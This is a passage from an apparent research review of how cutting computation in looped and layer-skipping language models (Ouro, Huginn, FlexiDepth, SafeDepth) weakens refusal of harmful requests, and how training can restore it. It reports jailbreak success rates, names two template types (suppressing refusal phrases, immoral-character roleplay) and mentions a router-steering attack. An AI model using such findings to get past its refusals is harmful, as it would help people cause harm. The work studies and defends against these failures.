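The fourth method supports the finding for two of the three Ouro models tested with it. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking preferred the complying sentence for 40.5% of harmful prompts at four loops, 70.0% at two and 77.0% at one. For harmless prompts, the figure changed little, from 76.0% at four loops to 78.0% at one. The base Ouro-1.4B also shifted toward complying with fewer loops, but Ouro-2.6B-Thinking did not. The method is useful only for comparing depths, since at full depth Ouro-1.4B preferred the complying sentence for 89.5% of harmful prompts but refused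 88.7% of them when it wrote its own answers.

The choice of judge affects the size of the loss more than its direction. With Ouro-2.6B-Thinking run for one loop, the main judge measured harmful compliance at 34.4%, and a larger judge from the same family measured it at 20.4%. Both judges measured less than 4% at full depth.

### What fewer loops cost

The table gives the results for the two Thinking models. Safety figures cover only answers that passed the filter.

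| Model | Loops | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 30.8% | 30.6% | 17.3% | 0.133 | 62.2% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 69.2% | 70.5% | 6.2% | 0.644 | 20.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 3 | 79.2% | 85.7% | 7.2% | 0.785 | 5.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 77.5% | 87.3% | 4.6% | 0.827 | 3.8% |
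| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 51.7% | 59.6% | 13.3% | 0.463 | 34.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 78.3% | 86.2% | 6.1% | 0.801 | 5.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 3 | 78.3% | 88.1% | 6.5% | 0.815 | 3.8% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 80.0% | 88.5% | 5.0% | 0.834 | 3.5% |

With half its loops, the smaller model kept 89% of its maths accuracy but gave harmful help more than five times as often. An operator who checked only the maths score would probably accept that setting. The larger model was nearly as safe at two loops as at four, but it became unsafe at one loop, where 96% of its answers to harmful prompts were still coherent.

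Azizi and colleagues conclude that looped models lose refusal before other abilities, whereas the ordinary models they pruned lost maths first. The evidence for this order is mixed. At one loop, all three models they compared kept a smaller share of their refusal gap than of their maths accuracy, but the difference was statistically clear only for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

Whether refusal fades before ability also depends on which ability is compared. At two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 78% of its refusal gap. Zhu and colleagues, who used different generation settings, found that at the same depth it kept about 70% of its score on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam, and 54% on a 2025 mathematics competition. At one loop it scored only 2% on SuperGPQA. Refusal therefore fades sooner than grade-school maths but later than harder reasoning. This is still a practical danger because many people who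 run a 1.4-billion-parameter model need only the easier abilities.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Azizi and colleagues tested whether the shallow model fails to refuse because it can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier, to the running vector after each loop and scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the AUC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four, so nearly all the information was already present after the first loop.

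In one published example of the problem, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking was run at one loop on a prompt requesting help with insider trading. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was illegal, repeated the warning in its reply, and then outlined the steps anyway.

Refusal appears to depend on a particular direction in the model's internal vector space, along which the prompts it refuses differ from those it answers. This direction changes from loop to loop. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, its cosine similarity with the full-depth direction was 0.486 after one loop, 0.910 after two and 0.989 after three. Azizi and colleagues infer that the early vector contains information about harm, but not yet in the form that leads to refusal.

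Removing this direction from the vectors of the base Ouro-1.4B at full depth cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13%, so refusal in that model clearly depends on it. The same change had less effect on Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (98% to 75%) and very little on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (95% to 89%). Strengthening the direction at one loop made Ouro-1.4B-Thinking refuse more selectively, but it still refused 69% of harmless prompts. The other two models refused more harmful and harmless prompts, and the gap between the two refusal rates barely changed. This kind of steering therefore provides evidence about the cause but does not work as a repair.

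The size of the shift in direction does not fully predict the loss of refusal. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking fits the explanation, since its direction had settled the most after one loop (a similarity of 0.842) and it kept the largest share of its refusal gap. The two smaller models do not fit, because the base Ouro-1.4B had the less settled direction (0.412) yet kept 36% of its refusal gap, while Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16%.

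Zhu and colleagues had suggested a different cause, that a shallow model has trouble distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They plotted the vectors for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions along the directions in which the vectors varied most. The two groups became easier to tell apart as the number of loops increased, and most of the unsafe answers came from questions near the boundary between them. The two accounts are compatible, because such a plot can miss a smaller difference that a trained probe can find. Harm may be detectable after one loop but not yet prominent enough to control the answer.

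### Why choosing the depth at run time does not solve the problem

Nothing in its training encourages Ouro's exit gate to give harmful requests more loops, although doing so could protect the model without any other defense. In a final stage of training, the gate learns to continue when another loop would noticeably improve the prediction of the next token, regardless of whether the request is harmful. At the setting that exits earliest, the gate used an average of 2.44 loops on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. The difference was at most 0.06 loops in every model.

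The gate did preserve refusal in one model. On the base Ouro-1.4B, it used an average of 1.85 loops and gave a refusal gap of 0.703, while a fixed loop count with the same computation would give about 0.466. The gate can stop at a different loop for each token, so it may have used more loops on the words that determine whether an answer becomes a refusal. On the two Thinking models, the gate did at most slightly better than a fixed loop count.

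A system could also choose the number of loops separately for each request. Azizi and colleagues first simulated perfect choices, using the model's responses at every depth. On Ouro-1.4B, these choices gave a refusal gap of 0.896 with an average of 1.52 loops, better than the model's 0.712 at full depth (before filtering). This is an optimistic limit because the simulation picks the best of four answers after all of them have been generated.

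They then simulated choosing the depth based only on whether each request was harmful, with one depth for all harmful requests, another for all harmless ones, and a limit on the average number of loops. This did little better than a fixed loop count, and sometimes did worse. Using fewer loops on harmless requests backfired because the model refuses more of them at one loop.

This negative result depends on the mix of prompts. In the test, 57% of the prompts were harmful, so giving all of them four loops used up most of the allowance. If only one request in 100 were harmful, and harmful requests got four loops and harmless ones got two, the average would be 2.02 loops. With the rates in the table above, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking would then have a refusal gap of 0.873 − 0.062 = 0.811, almost the same as the 0.827 it has at full depth. Choosing the depth by harmfulness might work in ordinary use, but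 it would need a reliable detector running alongside the model, and a system with such a detector could refuse harmful requests directly. It would also be a check at run time, so it would not give default refusal.

### Three ways to apply the safety loss

The remaining option is to change the training. Azizi and colleagues used LoRA to train three versions of the base Ouro-1.4B on the same data. The data consisted of 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions with answers, and 600 maths problems with worked solutions. The worked solutions keep the model from learning to answer everything in a line or two.

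Only the loss differed. Let ℓ(k) be the loss when the output head reads the vector after loop k. The standard method uses the last loop:

final-loop loss = ℓ(4).

The second version, the exit-gate mixture, combines the loops according to the gate's stopping probabilities. The third draws one loop for each training example:

random-loop loss = ℓ(k), with k equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4.

Over many examples, this amounts to minimising the average of the four losses, but each step computes only one of them. The table compares the results at one, two and four loops.

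| Training loss | Loops | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 1 | 66.4% | 40.0% | 0.264 | 27.0% | 43.3% |
| None (released model) | 2 | 71.6% | 15.1% | 0.565 | 23.6% | 70.0% |
| None (released model) | 4 | 88.7% | 15.0% | 0.737 | 7.9% | 78.3% |
| Final loop | 1 | 98.3% | 86.5% | 0.118 | 0.9% | 31.7% |
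| Final loop | 2 | 98.8% | 44.9% | 0.539 | 1.2% | 61.7% |
| Final loop | 4 | 97.7% | 23.6% | 0.741 | 0.4% | 80.0% |
| Exit-gate mixture | 1 | 99.1% | 92.6% | 0.066 | 0.9% | 31.7% |
| Exit-gate mixture | 2 | 98.5% | 37.3% | 0.612 | 1.2% | 67.5% |
| Exit-gate mixture | 4 | 97.3% | 23.6% | 0.737 | 1.2% | 84.2% |
| Random loop | 1 | 98.4% | 58.5% | 0.399 | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| Random loop | 2 | 97.7% | 27.5% | 0.701 | 1.2% | 66.7% |
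| Random loop | 4 | 97.3% | 17.6% | 0.797 | 1.5% | 78.3% |

All three losses nearly eliminated help with harmful requests at one loop, including the final-loop loss, which measured only the last loop. Ordinary safety training therefore carried over to shallow depths in this model, but it made the model refuse indiscriminately there. It probably carried over because every loop uses the same weights, so training the fourth loop to refuse also changes the first. The harmless examples teach the model when to answer, but the final-loop loss applies them only at full depth, while the random-loop loss also applies them at one, two and three loops.

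Random-loop training reduced the problem but did not solve it. At one loop, the retrained model still refused 58.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 40.0% for the released model. These prompts are hard cases, because half match harmful prompts by topic and the rest, from XSTest, sound dangerous. The rate for everyday requests is probably lower, but a model that refuses most questions of this kind is of little use. The retrained model also solved only 30% of the maths problems at that depth, down from 43.3% before training.

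Running two loops is a more realistic setting for someone who wants to save computation. At two loops, random-loop training reduced harmful compliance from 23.6% to 1.2% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 15.1% to 27.5%. Final-loop training also brought harmful compliance to 1.2%, but the model then refused 44.9% of harmless prompts.

More harmless training data helped only a little. Azizi and colleagues added 700 harmless prompts that look harmful in one run and 700 ordinary instructions in another. At one loop, the two models refused 46.5% and 42.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 49.5% without the additions. (These rates are apparently for all answers, without the filter, which would explain why the last figure is below 58.5%.)

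### Repeat runs, accuracy and unfamiliar prompts

The researchers repeated final-loop and random-loop training from scratch with three random seeds. At one loop, the refusal gap averaged 0.430 (range 0.371 to 0.520) for the random-loop loss and 0.066 (range 0.024 to 0.118) for the final-loop loss, so the random-loop advantage is unlikely to be luck. At two loops, the advantage was smaller, with averages of 0.693 for random-loop and 0.614 for final-loop, and the ranges overlapped. They trained the exit-gate mixture only once.

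Maths accuracy at full depth was 78.3% both before training and after the first random-loop run. Random-loop training averaged 75.0% across the three seeds, compared with 78.9% for final-loop training. With only 120 problems per test, these differences are too small to show whether random-loop training reduces maths accuracy. The training data also included problems of the same type, which may have hidden some loss of general ability.

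The safety data contained only plain harmful requests. Azizi and colleagues tested whether the trained models would also refuse requests that used two common jailbreak templates. One template discourages the usual refusal phrases, and the other asks for the reply of an immoral fictional character. The figures below give the highest harmful compliance at any of the four loop counts.

| Template | Released model | Final-loop training | Random-loop training |
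|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases discouraged | 35.4% | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| Immoral character | 72.1% | 15.5% | 23.3% |

Both methods made these jailbreaks much less successful, and final-loop training did so more than random-loop training. The benefit of random-loop training was again that the model refused fewer harmless prompts, but only under one of the two templates. With the character template at full depth, it refused 37.6% of them, compared with 53.8% after final-loop training.

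### Huginn and a longer range of depths

Huginn-0125 gives clearer evidence that final-loop training can fail to prevent harmful help at shallow depths. The released model had little safety behaviour. It gave harmful help on 45.5% of harmful prompts even at 32 loops, so Azizi and colleagues trained it on the same refusal data and compared the two losses at six loop counts.

| Loops | Final loop: refusal gap | Final loop: harmful compliance | Final loop: coherent answers | Random loop: refusal gap | Random loop: harmful compliance | Random loop: coherent answers |
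|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.194 | 19.4% | 11.9% | 0.003 | 0.8% | 96.2% |
| 2 | −0.050 | 43.2% | 42.7% | 0.119 | 2.7% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 0.453 | 19.4% | 83.5% | 0.379 | 4.0% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 0.523 | 4.0% | 97.3% | 0.458 | 2.7% | 98.5% |
| 16 | 0.568 | 3.1% | 98.5% | 0.531 | 2.3% | 98.5% |
| 32 | 0.570 | 3.1% | 98.1% | 0.532 | 1.9% | 98.8% |

After final-loop training, the model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests at 32 loops and 19.4% at four loops, where most of its answers were still coherent. After random-loop training, it complied with no more than 4.0% at any loop count tested. Random-loop training also made the model's text much less repetitive at one and two loops.

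After random-loop training, Huginn's refusal gap at one loop was 0.003, so it refused harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate. It complied with 0.8% of harmful prompts at that depth, most likely because it refused almost everything. From four loops upward, final-loop training produced the wider gap. Training Huginn at random depths therefore prevented harmful help, but over most of its range it made the model slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

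The pattern reversed on Ouro, where both losses prevented harmful help and random-loop training improved the refusal gap. The cause is unclear because the Ouro and Huginn model families differ in size, training data and which part of the network repeats. Huginn also has many more possible depths, so each gets fewer examples.

### Preference training at every loop

Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea with direct preference optimization on Ouro models that had already had supervised safety training. Their LoopDPO method averages the preference loss over all four loops, which is the average that random sampling approximates. It did no better than ordinary preference training on the last loop. Across the four loop counts, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests for the 1.4B model was 19.6% with LoopDPO and 17.7% with ordinary training. For the 2.6B model, the rates were 39.4%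 with LoopDPO and 37.4% with ordinary training.

This is consistent with the results of Azizi and colleagues on Ouro, where covering every loop also did not reduce help with harmful requests. It suggests that averaging a loss over depths is not enough when training on that loss leaves the model failing to refuse many harmful requests.

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, SafeBridge, makes several further changes. It gives loops 2, 3 and 4 a few weights of their own, so that training can adjust one loop without changing the others in the same way. After each layer, the output u becomes

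u · (1 + tanh(a)) + b,

where a and b are separate lists of numbers for each loop and layer. Both start at zero, which leaves the model unchanged when training begins. SafeBridge also passes a copy of the vector after loop 2, where the model was relatively safe, directly to later loops. Together these additions increase the number of parameters by about 0.02%.

The loss changes too. Ordinary preference training only ranks two answers, so SafeBridge adds a penalty based on whether each answer is safe. It also gives more weight to the loops with the highest losses. For losses w(2), w(3) and w(4), it uses a smooth maximum,

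τ · log( average of e^(w/τ) ),

which is close to the ordinary average when τ is large and close to the largest loss when τ is small. Half of the main loss uses this and the other half uses the plain average. A last term discourages an answer's safety score from falling between one loop and the next.

SafeBridge reduced attack success on plain harmful requests to 3.9% for the 1.4B model and 5.0% for the 2.6B model. In jailbreak tests of the 1.4B model, it reduced average success to 4.6%, compared with 21.1% for ordinary preference training and 21.9% for LoopDPO. The safety labels mattered most. On a smaller set of jailbreak tests, removing the label penalty raised average success from 4.4% to 20.8%, while removing the separate weights for each loop raised it to 15.4%. But with SafeDPO, an existing method that uses the same labels without accounting for depth, 20.9% of attacks still succeeded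 in the main test. The labels therefore seem to work best when combined with training aimed at each loop.

SafeBridge never trains the first loop directly, and at some depths it led to moderately more refusals of harmless requests than ordinary preference training did. Nobody has compared it with random-loop training on the same data and prompts.

### Ordinary early-exit language models

No published study appears to have trained an ordinary text model to refuse at a range of early exits. The closest work in a standard transformer comes from Li and Harris, who add a safety objective to layer skipping.

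Training at varied depths is a well-established way to save computation. *A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient llm inference* (2026) describes LayerDrop, a 2020 method that drops layers during training so that users can later remove some without retraining. *KnapSpec* (2026) discusses LayerSkip and a similar method called Kangaroo, which trains a small adapter so that the early layers can draft text for the full model. These methods are designed for speed, and none trains the early exits to refuse.

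A developer could combine the two kinds of training by first using LayerSkip's method to get fluent text from the exits, then applying a safety loss at a random exit for each example. The results from looped models don't show that this would work. Ouro uses the same 24 layers in every loop, so training at one depth changes the computation at all of them. In an ordinary 32-layer model, a loss applied after layer 16 trains only the first 16 layers, and layers 17 to 32 then receive altered vectors. Such a model also has many more exits than Ouro's four, and Huginn's narrower refusal gaps suggest that a wider range of depths may make selective refusal harder to learn.

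## Learning which layers to skip without losing refusals

Unlike early exit, layer skipping can keep later layers, so a router can learn which of them the model needs to refuse harmful requests. Li and Harris used a method called SafeDepth to train such a router for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model from Meta. The resulting model gave far fewer harmful answers than FlexiDepth, an earlier layer-skipping model, but on disguised requests it still gave roughly three to five times as many as the full network.

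### Skipping trained only for speed

FlexiDepth, from Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, skips whole layers. The same team, Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *DiffSkip*, describe a variant that always runs a layer's attention part and skips only its feed-forward part. Both methods freeze Llama's weights and add two small trained parts to each of the last 16 layers: a router, and an adapter that stands in for the skipped computation. In simplified form, training minimises

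loss = next-token loss + α · (layers used per token)²,

where α sets how strongly training favours skipping. The training data are general instructions, and neither term measures refusal.

FlexiDepth did almost as well as the full model at maths but gave unsafe answers much more often. With about eight layers skipped, it solved 66.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 67.9% for the full model. Li and Harris also tested it on WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that often hide a harmful request inside a story or a role. The full Llama gave unsafe answers to 8.33% of these prompts, DiffSkip to 31.25% and FlexiDepth to 41.67%. These rates are consistent with 8, 30 and 40 unsafe answers out of 96.

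The damage showed mainly on disguised requests. In JailbreakBench, another public set, FlexiDepth gave unsafe answers to 41.0% of the jailbreak prompts but only 2.0% of the plain requests. A developer who tested it only on plain requests could easily have missed the problem.

A method called Router-Tuning did worse on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The version that skips whole layers solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems, slightly more than the original's 70.7%, and seldom repeated itself. But it gave unsafe answers to 81.1% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, up from the original's 4.4%. Adjusted for answer length, it also used about as much computation per answer as the original, so the increase in unsafe answers may come as much from how the method trains as from the layers it skips.

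### Skipping while reading and skipping while writing

A language model reads the whole prompt (prefill) before it writes the answer (decoding). Li and Harris made the trained FlexiDepth model run all its layers in one phase or both. The table gives unsafe-answer rates on four sets of harmful requests and over-refusal on XSTest.

| Layers run | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | Over-refusal |
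|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiDepth's usual choice | 41.67% | 11.9% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| All layers while reading | 9.6% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 27.6% |
| All layers while writing | 36.4% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| All layers in both phases | 7.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 7.2% |

Running every layer while reading the prompt cut the rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from about 42% to 10%. Running every layer only while writing the answer hardly helped, and the rate rose slightly on two of the other sets. The first figure in the WildJailbreak column appears to come from 96 prompts and the others from 250, but the drop is too large to be explained by that difference.

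When the model ran every layer while processing the prompt but skipped some while generating the answer, it also refused 27.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. That rate fell to 7.2% when the model ran every layer in both phases, so the mismatch between the two phases may cause some of the over-refusal.

In *AVERT*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) run every layer for the prompt and the first two answer tokens, and skip layers only after that. They chose this design to reduce computation during decoding, but it also keeps every layer running in the phase that mattered most for safety in FlexiDepth. Their main tests cover answer quality, maths and instruction following, so it remains unknown whether a model using AVERT still refuses harmful requests or refuses too much.

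### Which layers matter

Running more layers does not always make answers safer. Li and Harris restored one skipped layer at a time, from layer 17 to layer 32, and left FlexiDepth's other choices unchanged. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model read the prompt cut unsafe answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 cut them only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Li and Harris also report that restoring some layers raised the rate. All the figures are multiples of 1/32, so the sample may have been as small as 32 prompts. In that case, restoring layer 23 reduced the number of unsafe answers by one, while restoring layer 18 or layer 20 reduced it by nine.

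Restoring layer 18 only while the model was writing left the rate at 50.0%, so a layer can matter in one phase but not the other. A simple rule such as "always run at least 28 layers" would not account for both differences.

The skipped layers don't seem to be the ones that recognise harm. A linear probe on the vector after layer 16, the last layer before FlexiDepth can skip anything, separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 got a harmful answer even though the probe at layer 20 had flagged them as harmful. Azizi and colleagues found a similar split between recognising harm and refusing in looped models, and *HARC* (2026) reports that the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

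Running or skipping a single later layer could determine whether the model refused. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it ran layer 21 but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. Such reversals were rare. Skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, while another 170 refusals remained refusals. Restoring one layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal.

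### Building the skip path

SafeDepth puts a choice at all 32 layers, for every token. Llama's own weights stay fixed throughout.

The first step is to reduce the mismatch that skipping creates at the next layer. SafeDepth sends the skipped token through an adapter,

A(h) = h + W_up · σ(W_down · norm(h)),

where h is the incoming vector, σ is a nonlinear function, and the two matrices squeeze the vector to a smaller size and expand it again. Training pushes A(h) toward F(h), the output of the full layer:

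adapter loss = ‖A(h) − F(h)‖² + λ · (1 − cosine similarity of A(h) and F(h)).

If a token skipped a layer entirely, later tokens would also be unable to attend to it in that layer. Attention uses two vectors from each token, a key that determines how much weight later tokens give it and a value that carries the information they take from it. SafeDepth still computes the key and value for a skipped token, as FlexiDepth does, but skips the rest of the attention and feed-forward computation.

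The router then scores the two actions, run and skip:

scores = W₂ · σ(W₁ · norm(h) + e_layer + e_phase) + b.

The vector e_layer identifies the layer, and e_phase indicates whether the model is reading or writing, so the router can treat layer 18 differently in the two phases. The router takes the action with the higher score and skips the layer if the scores tie. This hard choice has no usable gradient for training, so SafeDepth uses the actual choice to compute the output and the underlying probabilities to compute how to adjust the router.

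In phase one, the router and the adapters learn together from general instruction data with

loss = next-token loss + λ₁ · KL + λ₂ · average probability of running a layer.

The KL term compares the skipping model's predictions with those of the full Llama. In the tests without phase two, this term wasn't enough to keep the model refusing harmful requests, though it could in principle pass on some refusals because Llama itself refuses such requests.

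### Tracing an unsafe answer to single decisions

In phase two, it is hard to tell which of thousands of routing decisions caused an unsafe answer. To find out, Li and Harris take a harmful request that got an unsafe answer, reverse the router's decisions at one layer for all the prompt's tokens, and generate the whole answer again. If the new answer is safe, they restore the original decisions and then reverse the decision for one token at a time at that layer, generating a new answer each time. For a 100-token prompt, trying all 32 layers and then every token at one of them would mean generating 132 answers.

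Each change alters the vectors that later layers receive, so the router makes all its later decisions again. The search tries both running skipped layers and skipping more layers, since skipping a layer can also make an answer safer. A change succeeds only if the new answer is safe, complete and free of endless repetition. If no single change works, the search tries a limited number of combinations and keeps a successful one as a group.

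The router then learns to prefer the successful changes. Let S be the router's score for a changed decision, or the average score for a group. For each request,

loss = −log( sum of e^S over successful changes / sum of e^S over all changes tried ).

Suppose the search tried three changes and one worked. If all three scores are equal, the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. Raising the successful change's score by 2 lowers the loss to about 0.24. A second term preserves the decisions behind answers that were already safe and useful, including answers to harmless requests.

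After each update, Li and Harris generate new answers and search again, because the faults may now be in different places. Phase two changes only the router. The search happens only during training, so the finished model needs no judge and no repeated answers at run time.

### Safety gains and the remaining gap

The next table compares the models built on Llama. The first five columns of figures are unsafe-answer rates. ShortGPT and LaCo each shrink the network from 32 layers to 24.

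| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | HarmBench, human jailbreaks | JailbreakBench attacks | StrongREJECT | XSTest over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Llama | 8.33% | 3.77% | 9.00% | 4.50% | 0.32% | 4.40% | 70.36% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 11.95% | 55.44% | 41.00% | 1.60% | 12.00% | 65.66% |
| DiffSkip | 31.25% | 11.95% | 45.56% | 34.50% | 2.24% | 12.00% | 63.28% |
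| ShortGPT | 60.42% | 70.44% | 87.00% | 65.50% | 73.16% | 76.80% | 2.05% |
| LaCo | 41.67% | 20.75% | 62.94% | 43.50% | 25.88% | 46.40% | 2.58% |
| SafeDepth | 30.21% | 5.72% | 25.25% | 21.00% | 0.92% | 4.00% | 66.64% |

SafeDepth's clearest gain is on HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, where it cut unsafe answers from FlexiDepth's 55.44% to 25.25%. Over-refusal also fell, from 12% to 4%, so the model did not become safer by refusing everything. On the plainer requests in HarmBench and StrongREJECT, it was nearly as safe as the full model.

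On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth's 30.21% is still well above the full model's 8.33% and only one answer in 96 better than DiffSkip. With so few prompts, each rate has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, and even the 11-point improvement over FlexiDepth could be partly due to chance. SafeDepth closed about a third of the gap between FlexiDepth and the full model on WildJailbreak, compared with about two-thirds on HarmBench's human jailbreaks, even though its safety training used WildJailbreak's own training prompts.

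The full model's low WildJailbreak rate comes partly from caution. It refused 21.88% of the harmless prompts in that collection, compared with 8.59% for SafeDepth and 5.47% for FlexiDepth. If every safe answer to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal, the refusal gaps are about 0.70 for the full model, 0.61 for SafeDepth and 0.53 for FlexiDepth. By that measure, SafeDepth recovered about half of what FlexiDepth lost, but DiffSkip also has a gap of 0.61.

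### Whether skipping saves computation

On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth did 24.5% less computation than FlexiDepth but about 35% more than the full Llama, counting the matrix operations for the prompt and the whole answer. The full model did less because it usually refused, and a short refusal from a full model can take less computation than a long harmful answer from a shortened one. The full model's answers averaged 123 tokens, compared with 252 for SafeDepth and 358 for FlexiDepth.

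On GSM8K, where every model should give a full solution, SafeDepth used 29.7% less computation than the full Llama and 18.6% less than FlexiDepth. Some of the savings came from shorter solutions, which averaged 145 tokens against the full model's 167. Li and Harris measure the savings in operations, and fewer operations may not make the answer faster. They time SafeDepth against versions of itself but give no comparable time for the full model.

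SafeDepth lost more accuracy on knowledge questions than on maths. It scored 58.79% on MMLU, compared with 66.95% for the full model and 65.52% for FlexiDepth. This may be because SafeDepth can skip layers in the first half of the network. FlexiDepth doesn't skip those layers, because earlier work had found that doing so hurts performance. A developer who wants a model for factual questions might reasonably prefer FlexiDepth with some other safeguard.

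### What each part contributes

Li and Harris also tested SafeDepth with one part missing at a time.

| Version | WildJailbreak unsafe | XSTest over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No keys and values for skipped tokens | 68.80% | 66.00% | 0.83% |
| No adapters | 39.20% | 16.40% | 4.02% |
| No phase two | 46.80% | 15.20% | 67.78% |
| Complete SafeDepth | 30.21% | 4.00% | 66.64% |

The version without phase two is the most informative because it was good at maths but about as unsafe as FlexiDepth, so the better skip path alone did not protect refusal. Adding the safety search reduced both unsafe answers and over-refusal, but it also lowered maths accuracy by about one point and required 4.8% more computation. The first three WildJailbreak rates are consistent with a sample of 250 prompts and the last with a sample of 96, so the size of the drop in unsafe answers is uncertain.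 The drop in over-refusal is more certain because both rates come from the same XSTest prompts.

The other two parts mainly keep the model working. Without them, it could no longer do grade-school maths, and we can learn little about refusal from its safety scores.

### Pruned models that break down

The same caution applies to ShortGPT and LaCo. ShortGPT is the Block Influence method of Men and colleagues, and LaCo merges later layers into an earlier one. Both scored under 3% on GSM8K and 0% on harder maths and two programming tests.

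The number of layers removed matters a great deal. In the FlexiDepth experiments, a model shortened with ShortGPT solved 53.6% of GSM8K problems with four layers removed but only 0.1% with eight. With LaCo, the score fell from 58.1% to 6.5%. Pruning can damage arithmetic itself as well as the model's ability to write coherent text. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers and asked for just the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, and accuracy dropped sharply when the missing layer was one of certain middle layers.

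ShortGPT was scored as giving unsafe answers to 73% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests and refusing 77% of XSTest's harmless ones. The judge was probably labelling broken text, since these scores make little sense if taken literally. On WildJailbreak, 98% of ShortGPT's answers and 89% of LaCo's fell into repetition. *ShortOPD* (2026) describes such loops as the main failure when a 36-layer Qwen model loses up to 12 layers, with incoherence beyond that. Unlike Azizi and colleagues, Li and Harris did not discard repetitive answers before scoring, so the table probably reflects the pruned models' breakdown more than their willingness to help with harm.

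However, an answer that loops can still be correct. DiffSkip looped in 95% of its GSM8K answers and still got 63% of the problems right, so it must often have reached the answer and then failed to stop. Its unsafe answers on WildJailbreak may be just as usable despite the looping.

With eight layers removed, LaCo scored 65.6% on MMLU in the FlexiDepth experiments but 33.9% in Li and Harris's. The second merge evidently did more damage, and a better merge might also have kept more refusals. Neither pruned model was healed with safety examples, so the comparison cannot show that skipping protects refusal better than pruning followed by such healing.

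### What frozen weights mean for the claim

SafeDepth trained a router to choose paths through Llama's layers on which the model's existing refusals still work. Llama's weights were frozen, so the safety gain comes from the router and those weights together.

The router may occasionally add refusals that the full model lacks. In two published examples, SafeDepth refused requests that the full Llama complied with, one for a fake skincare testimonial and the other for a kidnapping plan presented as crime fiction. Li and Harris picked these examples afterwards, and the full model was safer across the tests, so the effect is minor at most.

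A study of a different kind of routing suggests that it matters where a model's safety is stored. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every weight of one such model, OLMoE, until it answered 99% to 100% of jailbreak prompts safely. When they then forced it to use its original routing while reading the prompt, the share of safe answers fell to between 54% and 61%. Much of the training had steered prompts around the unsafe experts without correcting them. When they instead fine-tuned the unsafe experts and then adjusted the router, the share stayed at 94% to 96% under the same test.

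The parallel with SafeDepth is imperfect, because restoring OLMoE's original routing brought back unsafe behaviour, whereas running all of Llama's layers brings back the safest version in the comparison. SafeDepth may still be vulnerable to prompts written to make its router choose an unsafe path. Liang and colleagues built an attack of this kind against their own model, and it succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 60% against the model with ordinary fine-tuning. Li and Harris report no such attack on SafeDepth.

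They also did not train Llama's weights on safety examples while it skipped layers, for instance by using LoRA with FlexiDepth's router. That experiment would show whether freezing the network limits how much refusal a router can recover, and whether a model with trained weights would keep refusing after someone changed the router.

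## Training with the units behind refusal switched off

SafeDepth keeps a model's weights fixed and chooses which layers to run. Several other groups instead change the weights so that refusal relies less on any one part of the network. Refusal can depend on a small share of a model's units, so cutting those units can remove refusal while leaving most other abilities intact. A unit, or neuron, is one of the numbers a layer computes before producing its output, and even a 1-billion-parameter model has more than 100,000 of them in its feed-forward parts.

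*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) attributes refusal to about 5% of a model's neurons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, attribute it to under 1% of parameters. The two figures count different things, but both are small. The remedy is to switch these units off during training so that the rest of the network learns to refuse without them.

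### Mask2Shield

In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose a set S of units in the original model that are linked to refusal. They choose S only once, then train on 600 pairs of requests, running the model differently on the harmful and harmless request in each pair.

For the harmful request, the units in S stay at zero during the first 50 tokens of the answer. The target answer is a refusal, and the loss is

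refusal loss = −average of log p(next refusal token | request and earlier tokens, with S off).

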